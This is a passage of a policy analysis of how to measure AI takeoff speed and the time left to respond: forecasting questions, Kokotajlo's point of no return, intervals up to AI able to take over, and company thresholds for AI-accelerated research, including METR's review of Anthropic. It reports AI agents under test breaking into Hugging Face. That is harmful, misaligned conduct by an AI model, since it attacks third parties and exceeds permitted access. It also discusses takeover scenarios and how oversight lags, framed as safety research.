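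Averages don't have this problem. In forecast A, the average date of superintelligence is four years after the average date of AGI, and the average takeoff also lasts four years. But averages are of little use when forecasters think superintelligence may never arrive, and a few extremely late dates can dominate them.

Published forecasts can conflict in a similar way. In October 2025, Metaculus users put weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first general system in June 2033, more than five and a half years later. The Metaculus median on a direct question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was under three years. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence years before the first general system, even though a superintelligence should be able to do whatever a general system can.

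The conflict could come from subtracting one forecast date from the other, or from differences between the groups of forecasters. About 1,700 people had forecast when weakly general AI would arrive and 1,800 had forecast when the general system would, but only 332 had estimated the interval between the two dates. The direct estimate is a better guide to what those 332 people thought about takeoff speed, but it doesn't show whether the larger groups would have agreed.

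### A model question

A better question would define both events with the same test and give every outcome a place in the answers. It could read:

> Suppose an AI first passes the human-level test before 2060. How many months later will an AI first pass the superintelligence test?

The human-level and superintelligence tests would use the same 300 tasks, drawn at random from the remote work people did in 2026 and weighted by pay. To pass the human-level test, an AI working without help would have to do at least 95% of the tasks as well as a typical professional. To pass the superintelligence test, expert judges who did not know whose work was whose would have to clearly prefer the AI's work to that of the best professionals available on 95% of the tasks. A named panel, with published rules for replacing its members, would run the tests every three months.

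If no AI passed the human-level test before 2060, the question would be void, and a separate question would ask how likely that was. Otherwise, it would stay open for 30 years from the date an AI passed, so a late start would not shorten the time allowed. A takeoff unfinished after 30 years would count as "more than 30 years" and stay in the calculation of the median. If an AI passed both tests in the same round, the answer would be "under three months". Half of the forecasters would give probabilities for fixed intervals, and the other half would give intervals for fixed probabilities.

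This question could not distinguish a two-day takeoff from a two-month one, because the panel tests only every three months. More frequent tests would help, but only if companies submitted their best systems promptly. If a company kept its AI secret, much of a takeoff could happen before the panel saw anything.

Restricting the question to human-level AI before 2060 might also make the estimated takeoff too short for a world in which AGI takes a century, because takeoff in Davidson's model tends to be faster when AGI is easier to develop. As with the bets that Christiano and Yudkowsky considered, nobody could be rewarded for a correct forecast if AI killed everyone, so forecasters who cared only about their scores would have no reason to give that possibility its proper weight.

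## Measures of the time available to respond

A measure of takeoff speed that helps governments and AI companies respond to danger should track either the danger or people's ability to control AI. People should be able to observe it early enough to carry out whatever response they plan. It should also be hard to game, because companies will have reasons to make the number look higher or lower once rules depend on it.

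These requirements often conflict because events closer to catastrophe are usually better indicators of danger but leave less time to respond. Even an early signal can come too late if a government that notices it on the first day still needs three years to act.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks forecasts should try to predict the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This point can come well before anything that looks like a takeover. He suggests it might be the day a company deploys a dangerous AI, the day the AI finishes training, or a time years earlier when less advanced systems set events on a bad course. He expects people to lose influence over an extended period rather than on a single day.

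Suppose an AI finishes training in March, a company deploys it in June, and it seizes control of a government in December. If nobody would have noticed the danger after March, the last chance to prevent the takeover was before then. Measuring the time until December would overestimate the time available to respond by nine months.

Fairly weak AI, still below human level, could also bring about the point of no return. Kokotajlo's examples include persuasion tools that make it much harder for society to solve problems together, and a company that dismisses the risk and uses its own AI to win the argument.

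The point of no return is defined in terms of control, but nobody could observe it early. In Kokotajlo's example of European conquest, people outside the West could do little to stop it by 1700 but would have had a much better chance in 1500. Even with three centuries of hindsight, this narrows the point of no return only to a 200-year window.

### Five conditions instead of a length

Kokotajlo also proposes a definition of slow takeoff that doesn't mention time. He calls a takeoff slower the more fully five conditions hold during the "crucial period" before the first major point of no return that AI might cause. He doesn't say how to measure these conditions, so the measurements in the table are only illustrations.

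| Condition | What it requires | Possible measurement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | Smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them | Serious incidents reported each year | Companies may hide incidents |
| Varied systems | The important AIs are not all close copies of one model | Share of AI computing that runs the most common model | Different models can have the same flaw |
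| Awareness of risk | Many more people are much more worried about AI | Surveys of officials and the public | AI could persuade people not to worry |
| Many capable actors | Progress is spread over many projects | Number of projects within six months of the leader | A project can keep its best system secret |
| A changed world | Important things happen fast, and the strategic situation differs from what people expected | Share of experts' five-year forecasts that failed | Forecasts can fail for reasons unrelated to AI |

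Kokotajlo himself raises the objection that the definition has no precise rule for deciding whether a takeoff was slow. He replies that it is better to work hard at making the right definition precise than to settle for an easy definition of something else.

This is a good reason to keep the conditions, but not to leave them so vague. Two forecasters could both give an 80% chance of a slow takeoff while thinking of different conditions, and nobody could show which was right. Reporting a separate answer for each of the five conditions would help. Kokotajlo sees it as an advantage that his list leads people to ask whether some conditions might hold without the others.

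A harder problem is that nobody can identify the crucial period until it is over. A government could get around this by asking every year which conditions would hold if the point of no return came within the next twelve months.

The conditions also describe how well prepared people are likely to be, rather than how fast AI is improving. A one-year takeoff could meet all five, while a 20-year takeoff could fail them all if one secret project made all the progress and nothing visibly went wrong.

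Not every condition clearly makes people safer, either. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* predicts that a slow takeoff would bring massive economic and technological changes, and probably social ones, before AI becomes superhuman. It concludes that slow takeoff is more likely to end well but not unambiguously safer. After such changes, officials would know more about what AI can do, but they might also be dealing with mass unemployment.

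In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, a reader called Ofer proposed a further condition, foreseeability. This condition fails if somebody creates an AI with a transformative capability when most actors, weighted by influence, think such an AI is very unlikely within a year. Ofer suggested that it might replace "warning shots", which originally meant shots fired deliberately to communicate a threat. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered a general category for how much AI surprises the people who matter.

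Foreseeability is easier to test than the other conditions on the list, because governments could record their forecasts in advance. If a government gives a particular capability a 2% chance of arriving within a year and a company achieves it in eight months, the condition has failed. But a government that gave every alarming capability a 30% chance would never fail the test, even if it understood very little.

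A reader of Kokotajlo's essay on another forum asked whether cooperation should also count, since companies and governments that listened to each other might agree to slow down. The other conditions don't cover whether people can act together once they recognise a danger.

### From governments waking up to AI able to take over

In the 2024 discussion of Arnold's post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, people proposed several intervals to replace the word "slow". One reader, who had rejected every proposed pair of words, suggested the interval between "wakeup", when AI is capable enough that senior people in government realise AGI and superintelligence are coming, and the point when a group of AI systems working together could take over the world if they wanted to. The reader cared about this interval because unprecedented government action could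 happen during it and still make a difference.

The time available to respond depends on people as well as AI. Suppose AI improves at the same rate in two worlds and could overcome unprepared governments by January 2032. In one world, officials recognise the threat in January 2031 and improve their defences so much that AI can't take over until January 2033. In the other, they recognise it in October 2031 and do nothing. The time available is two years in the first world and three months in the second.

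This makes the interval a good measure of control, but both ends are hard to date. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* disputes the title, arguing that officials who truly understood what AI companies claim to be building would immediately move to nationalise or ban it, rather than wonder what to do. By that standard, officials wake up only when they take drastic action, so the interval would exclude the time they spent deciding what to do.

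The end point, when AI becomes able to take over, is no easier to identify. The reader who proposed the interval acknowledged that many people think even superintelligent AI could never take over. If they are right, the interval would never end. Governments also couldn't safely test for this ability, so they would have to infer it from narrower tests, such as whether AI systems can break into secure computers or coordinate without anyone noticing.

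In Davidson's model, "wakeup" means that exciting demonstrations convince investors to put more money into AI, which allows companies to train larger systems, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Investors could easily wake up years before officials do. Their wakeup speeds up AI development, whereas a government wakeup might slow it down.

One participant in the 2024 discussion cared most about the time from the first transformatively useful AI to generally superhuman AI, which is how long people would have useful AI before they had to deal with something far more capable. This participant preferred to define intervals by capability alone.

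The same reader also cared about the time from AI that triples research labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete, even if it is not much cleverer than they are. This interval has a more definite start, because researchers already estimate how much AI adds to research labour. Greenblatt's private 2026 estimate of 1.7 times suggests that the interval had not yet begun.

Another participant wanted to measure how much faster AI improves than people do. People can learn from AI systems, study how they work and use them as tools, so human abilities may rise too. If a new generation of AI appears every three months, inspectors who need six months to test each one fall further behind with every release. But if AI tools cut the test to two months, the inspectors can keep up, even though takeoff is just as fast in calendar time.

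This participant doubted that people would keep up for long, because an AGI's thinking might be very alien and progress in controlling AI might not speed up along with progress in building it. The inspectors would also have to trust the tools they used.

### The case for watching output

Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control before growth accelerates, which is a good reason not to rely on world output as an alarm. Output still has advantages over the newer measures, since statisticians all over the world already estimate it and no AI company could easily fake it.

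Economic output also affects the balance of power between countries. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first has twice the output of the second after three years. The faster-growing country could afford far more weapons and computing power, so its rivals would have reason to worry even if its AI did what people intended.

Rapid growth would probably also attract attention. If moderately fast growth came years before extreme growth, as Christiano expects, it would be a sign that at least two of Kokotajlo's conditions, awareness of risk and a changed world, were likely to hold. A participant in the discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI* thought the rise in capability around human level was a better guide to how hard alignment would be. Both measures are useful because defence ministries and safety researchers have different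 questions to answer.

Normal growth would be harder to interpret, and it would offer little reassurance in two scenarios. In the first, timelines are short, better software alone drives an intelligence explosion and nobody deliberately slows down. The reader who proposed the capability intervals did not expect world output to grow by as much as 25% a year before very superhuman AI in that scenario. In the second, which Kokotajlo describes, governments in a cold war keep most of the best AI research off the market.

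Share prices might move before output does. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked whether shares in companies such as Google would rise first, as investors anticipated profits from AI. Anyone can check share prices daily, but they reflect expected profits, which competition could push down while AI became more dangerous.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Measures of AI capability can also be late if outsiders see only the systems that companies release. The same release delay leaves outsiders further behind when research is faster. Suppose a company releases each system six months after building it. If progress becomes five times as fast, outsiders will miss as much progress during that delay as used to take two and a half years, and if it becomes 25 times as fast, they will miss as much as used to take 12.5 years.

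METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic found an acceleration that public models alone did not clearly show, which is evidence that a gap of this kind had opened. The gap may have been modest, since the low end of METR's estimate was only 1.3 times the earlier pace. The finding covers only one company, but it suggests that a government following public releases could miss an acceleration while it was happening.

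Outside testers also lack information about the models they can use. A participant in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* points out that testing whether an AI can apply its skills to unfamiliar work requires knowing what the developer trained it on, and outsiders don't. A high score could mean that the AI has learned a general skill or that it has practised very similar tasks.

Even an AI company can be slow to notice what its own systems have done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Access to company records would therefore help a regulator but wouldn't guarantee an early warning.

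The table gives a rough judgement of how the main candidates do on the four requirements. None of them meets all four.

| Measure | Tracks danger or control | Observable early | Leaves time to act | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | Yes, by definition | No | No | No, because its date is a matter of opinion |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Mostly | Partly | Yes, with yearly checks | No |
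| Wakeup to takeover | Yes | Start only, and roughly | Only if officials wake up early | No |
| Tripled research labour to AI beyond top scientists | Indirectly | Yes, inside companies | Probably | Only with outside inspection |
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | Fairly well | No | Not in a fast takeoff | Only if companies submit their best AI for testing |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Indirectly | Yes, with a large study | More than most | Fairly |
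| World output | Weakly | No | Only if growth comes before loss of control | Yes |

### Matching the measure to the decision

Someone scheduling alignment research needs to know how long AI will be able to help while people can still check its work. The closest measure is the time from when AI triples research labour to when it surpasses top scientists. Suppose this takes one year, and AI multiplies safety researchers' labour by 3 at the start and by 12 at the end, with the multiplier growing by a constant percentage each month. That year then provides as much labour as six and a half years without AI, two-thirds of it in the last six months. A research director should therefore use the first months to choose problems, reserve computing power and work out how to check what the AI produces.

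For people who hope to learn from weaker systems, the relevant measure is the time from the first transformatively useful AI to generally superhuman AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that OpenAI's strategy assumes slow, continuous takeoff on short timelines is the safest path, so this interval matters a great deal to the company. The Hugging Face attack gives an idea of how long learning takes. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on it on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. A six-month interval has room for four consecutive investigations of that length, and two and a half years has room for about 20.

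Counting warning shots isn't enough to measure the opportunity to respond, because people also have to apply what they learn from each incident to the next system. Close copies share their flaws, but a fix for one may work for all of them. More varied systems are less likely to fail in the same way, but a lesson from one is less likely to apply to the others. A measure based on warning shots should therefore also account for how similar the systems are.

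A government can judge whether a lead matters militarily by using Cotra's measure of physical technology, which converts months of lead into years of ordinary progress. A lead of months in AI itself could also amount to years of ordinary progress. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel finds it plausible that several years' worth of AI progress could happen in the year after AGI.

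Legislators need the longest warning. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, about 39 months later. In the hypothetical scenario described earlier, human-level AI arrives in July 2032 and superintelligence follows six months later. If the Commission responded by proposing a law that same month, and the law took as long as the AI Act, it would enter into force in October 2035, 33 months after superintelligence.

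Davidson's interval from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks gives more warning, because in the same scenario it starts in January 2030 and lasts two and a half years. But a law proposed on the interval's first day would enter into force in April 2033, three months after superintelligence. To have the law in force when human-level AI arrived, the Commission would need to propose it by April 2029, nine months before AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Waiting for unusual economic growth before proposing a law would delay it further, since statisticians would report the first unusual year early in 2034.

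The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, cites experts who think the step from AGI to superintelligence could take from a few months to a few years. Only the upper end of that range leaves enough time to pass a law like the AI Act. Even then, the Act's first bans applied only six months after it entered into force, and its rules for general-purpose models after twelve months.

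Legislators can move much faster in an emergency. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. Legislators can also update a law that is still under discussion, as negotiators did when they added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. But an emergency law works best when agencies already have the staff and knowledge to enforce it, and building such agencies takes longer than passing the law.

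*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* recommends focusing more on governance and institutional capacity if takeoff will be slow. However, the time it takes to pass laws suggests that a fast takeoff makes it more urgent to build that capacity in advance, because nobody could build it once takeoff had started. Legislators could also pass a law early that automatically applies stricter rules when AI research reaches a stated pace.

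## Research-pace thresholds in company and government rules

AI companies wrote the existing rules that take effect when AI research reaches a stated pace, and they apply these rules to themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do once its AI has them. All three lists include the ability to speed up or automate AI research.

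Government rules are less specific. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they assess risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm done, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident, and lets large developers choose their own thresholds. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for the pace of research.

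### What the companies' policies require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

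Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also has two levels. The first applies once Google has used a model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The second applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends stronger protection against model theft at the second level. The framework requires measures such as monitoring before Google releases these models or uses them internally in high-risk ways, but it requires only adequate security for further development.

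Anthropic has changed its threshold several times. From March 2025 it had two levels, which Anthropic (2026) describes as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

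Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of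 models. Automating research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it grows 81-fold.

The new baseline can be harder to double. Suppose a company's scores on some index rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 14 a year during its fastest extended period without AI help. A pace of 24 points a year is more than twice the 2018 to 2024 average but less than twice the fastest pace without AI help.

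| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help that AI gives each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or time needed for a new model generation | 2024, for the second condition | Several months, for the second condition | The same |
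| Anthropic, March 2025 | Automation of entry-level research, or growth in effective compute | 2018–2024, for the second level | One year, for the second level | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Progress a model could bring about | 2018–2024 | One year | The same |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Replacement of all researchers, or pace of AI progress | Expected pace without AI, and fastest extended pace without AI | A year's progress, observed or expected | The same |
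| Google, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | "Historical rates" | None | Internal governance body |
| Google, automation | Replacement of any AI research team | Cost of the human team | None | The same |

The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap when it crosses the automated research threshold. These include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of its risk report if the public version is heavily redacted. It promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations,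 for example if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Same facts, different results

Suppose a company's AI progress runs at twice its previous best pace for a year, mostly because of AI, while people still direct the research. This would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's first level, but it would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

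If a company's progress is five times as fast as normal for two months and then returns to normal, it makes 20 months of progress in a year, or 1.67 times the usual amount. That would not meet Anthropic's threshold unless Anthropic expects the burst to resume, and two months is probably too short to meet OpenAI's. Google could count the burst as meeting its threshold, because its framework doesn't specify how long the acceleration must last or how much is "substantial".

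Whether AI crosses a threshold can also depend on its cost. AI that could do all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's automation level.

### How Anthropic tested for a doubling

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares their recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate does not rule out a doubling, but Anthropic's share prospectus still stated in early November that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

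METR provided the main outside check. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

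*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR reviewed the August report as part of a broader 11-week investigation from August to October, examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the Haiku card's figure because METR included unreleased models. The interval includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, so these data could not show whether Anthropic was above or below it.

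The method of analysis mattered even more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also warned that the pace from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap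 for going faster.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says Anthropic doesn't think the model meets the threshold, but that this is uncertain. On 10 November Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the two statements don't conflict, because the card assesses Mythos 5.2 alone while the prospectus relies on forecasts of Anthropic's progress.

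### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

Suppose a company's computing power normally triples each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, as in Anthropic's example. Its effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or two units of progress if each tripling counts as one unit. One year, effective compute grows 81-fold, or four units. The pace has doubled, but computing power has grown fivefold instead of threefold, and the company has twice as many researchers as in the baseline period.

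A fivefold increase in computing power accounts for 1.46 units of progress, so the other 2.54 must have come from better algorithms. The company made two more units of progress than usual. The faster growth in computing power directly accounts for 0.46 of those two units, or 23%. The other 1.54 came from better algorithms, and the company has to work out how much of that was due to AI and how much to its additional staff.

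To do this, the company has to estimate how quickly its algorithms would have improved with the larger staff and no AI. Doubling the staff might have doubled the pace. But if research had also become harder, the company might have needed twice as many people just to keep its old pace.

| Progress in algorithms with the larger staff but no AI, units | Extra progress due to staff, units | Extra progress due to AI, units | AI's share of all extra progress |
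|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 52% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 77% |

Even a perfect estimate would not determine AI's share of the extra progress, because AI and staff multiply each other's effects. In the middle row, additional staff make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, and AI makes it another 1.69 times as fast. AI's share in the table includes all the progress beyond what the larger staff would have achieved alone. If the company instead counts only what AI would have added with the original staff, AI's contribution is 0.69 units, or 35% of the extra progress. The company also needs to estimate how much its new chips helped by allowing more experiments, and accounting for this would probably reduce AI's share further.

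The middle row also shows that the pace can double with a progress multiplier below 2. The company made four units of progress with AI and would have made 2.96 without it, so AI made overall progress 1.35 times as fast.

Whether this company crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on what "the rate we'd expect" without AI means. If that rate accounts for the additional staff and chips, the company would need almost six units of progress. If it continues the old trend, four units are enough, and the attribution condition has to exclude doublings that come from hiring or buying chips. The second reading seems more likely, because the first would make that condition nearly redundant.

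METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.6. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe in August that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That is compatible with METR's later estimate that the overall pace had nearly doubled.

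### Late and self-certified

These thresholds directly address the process that could most shorten the time available to respond. The main objection is that companies may recognise the acceleration too late. A company that waits to observe a full year at double the pace will have made two years of progress before its rules take effect. Under the second condition of OpenAI's Critical level, a company that waited four months would have made progress that would have taken 20 months at the 2024 pace.

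Anthropic reduces the delay by allowing itself to act on what it expects. But it concedes in its prospectus that it has noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards, and outsiders haven't seen enough of its forecasts to judge whether the November decision was reasonable.

The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only category OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.5 without external evaluators. It adds that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" or say how many months count as "several". A critique of Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly objects that the policy relies on internal judgement.

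The post about OpenAI proposes that companies halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon at 50% success has passed two months, or about 330 working hours. If the horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two months in about 11 months. The rule is clearer than OpenAI's, but it needs an agreed way to treat cheating, because different treatments changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon more than twentyfold. A similar disagreement over a later model could decide whether a company had to stop.

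Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to give outsiders a larger role. In a November essay described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed testers would also examine new models, and regulators could block their training or use. This would address self-certification better than publishing more data would, because inspectors could see evidence that companies refuse to give their rivals.

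Amodei's other proposals don't depend on measuring the pace. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development, and Amodei wants mandatory pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations. If a company produced a new generation every 180 days and made no progress during the pauses, the pauses would cut its pace by a quarter to a third. A company working at twice its old pace would slow to between 1.3 and 1.5 times its old pace. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers would presumably keep working during the pauses.

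Companies could also report research metrics to a regulator in confidence every quarter. Going by METR's investigation, these reports could include index scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys. If companies submitted their forecasts as well, the regulator could later check their accuracy. According to Anthropic's policy, thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure might be sensible if they triggered less demanding requirements. For example, an estimated speed-up of 1.5 times could trigger monthly reports and an outside review, without anyone having to decide whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.
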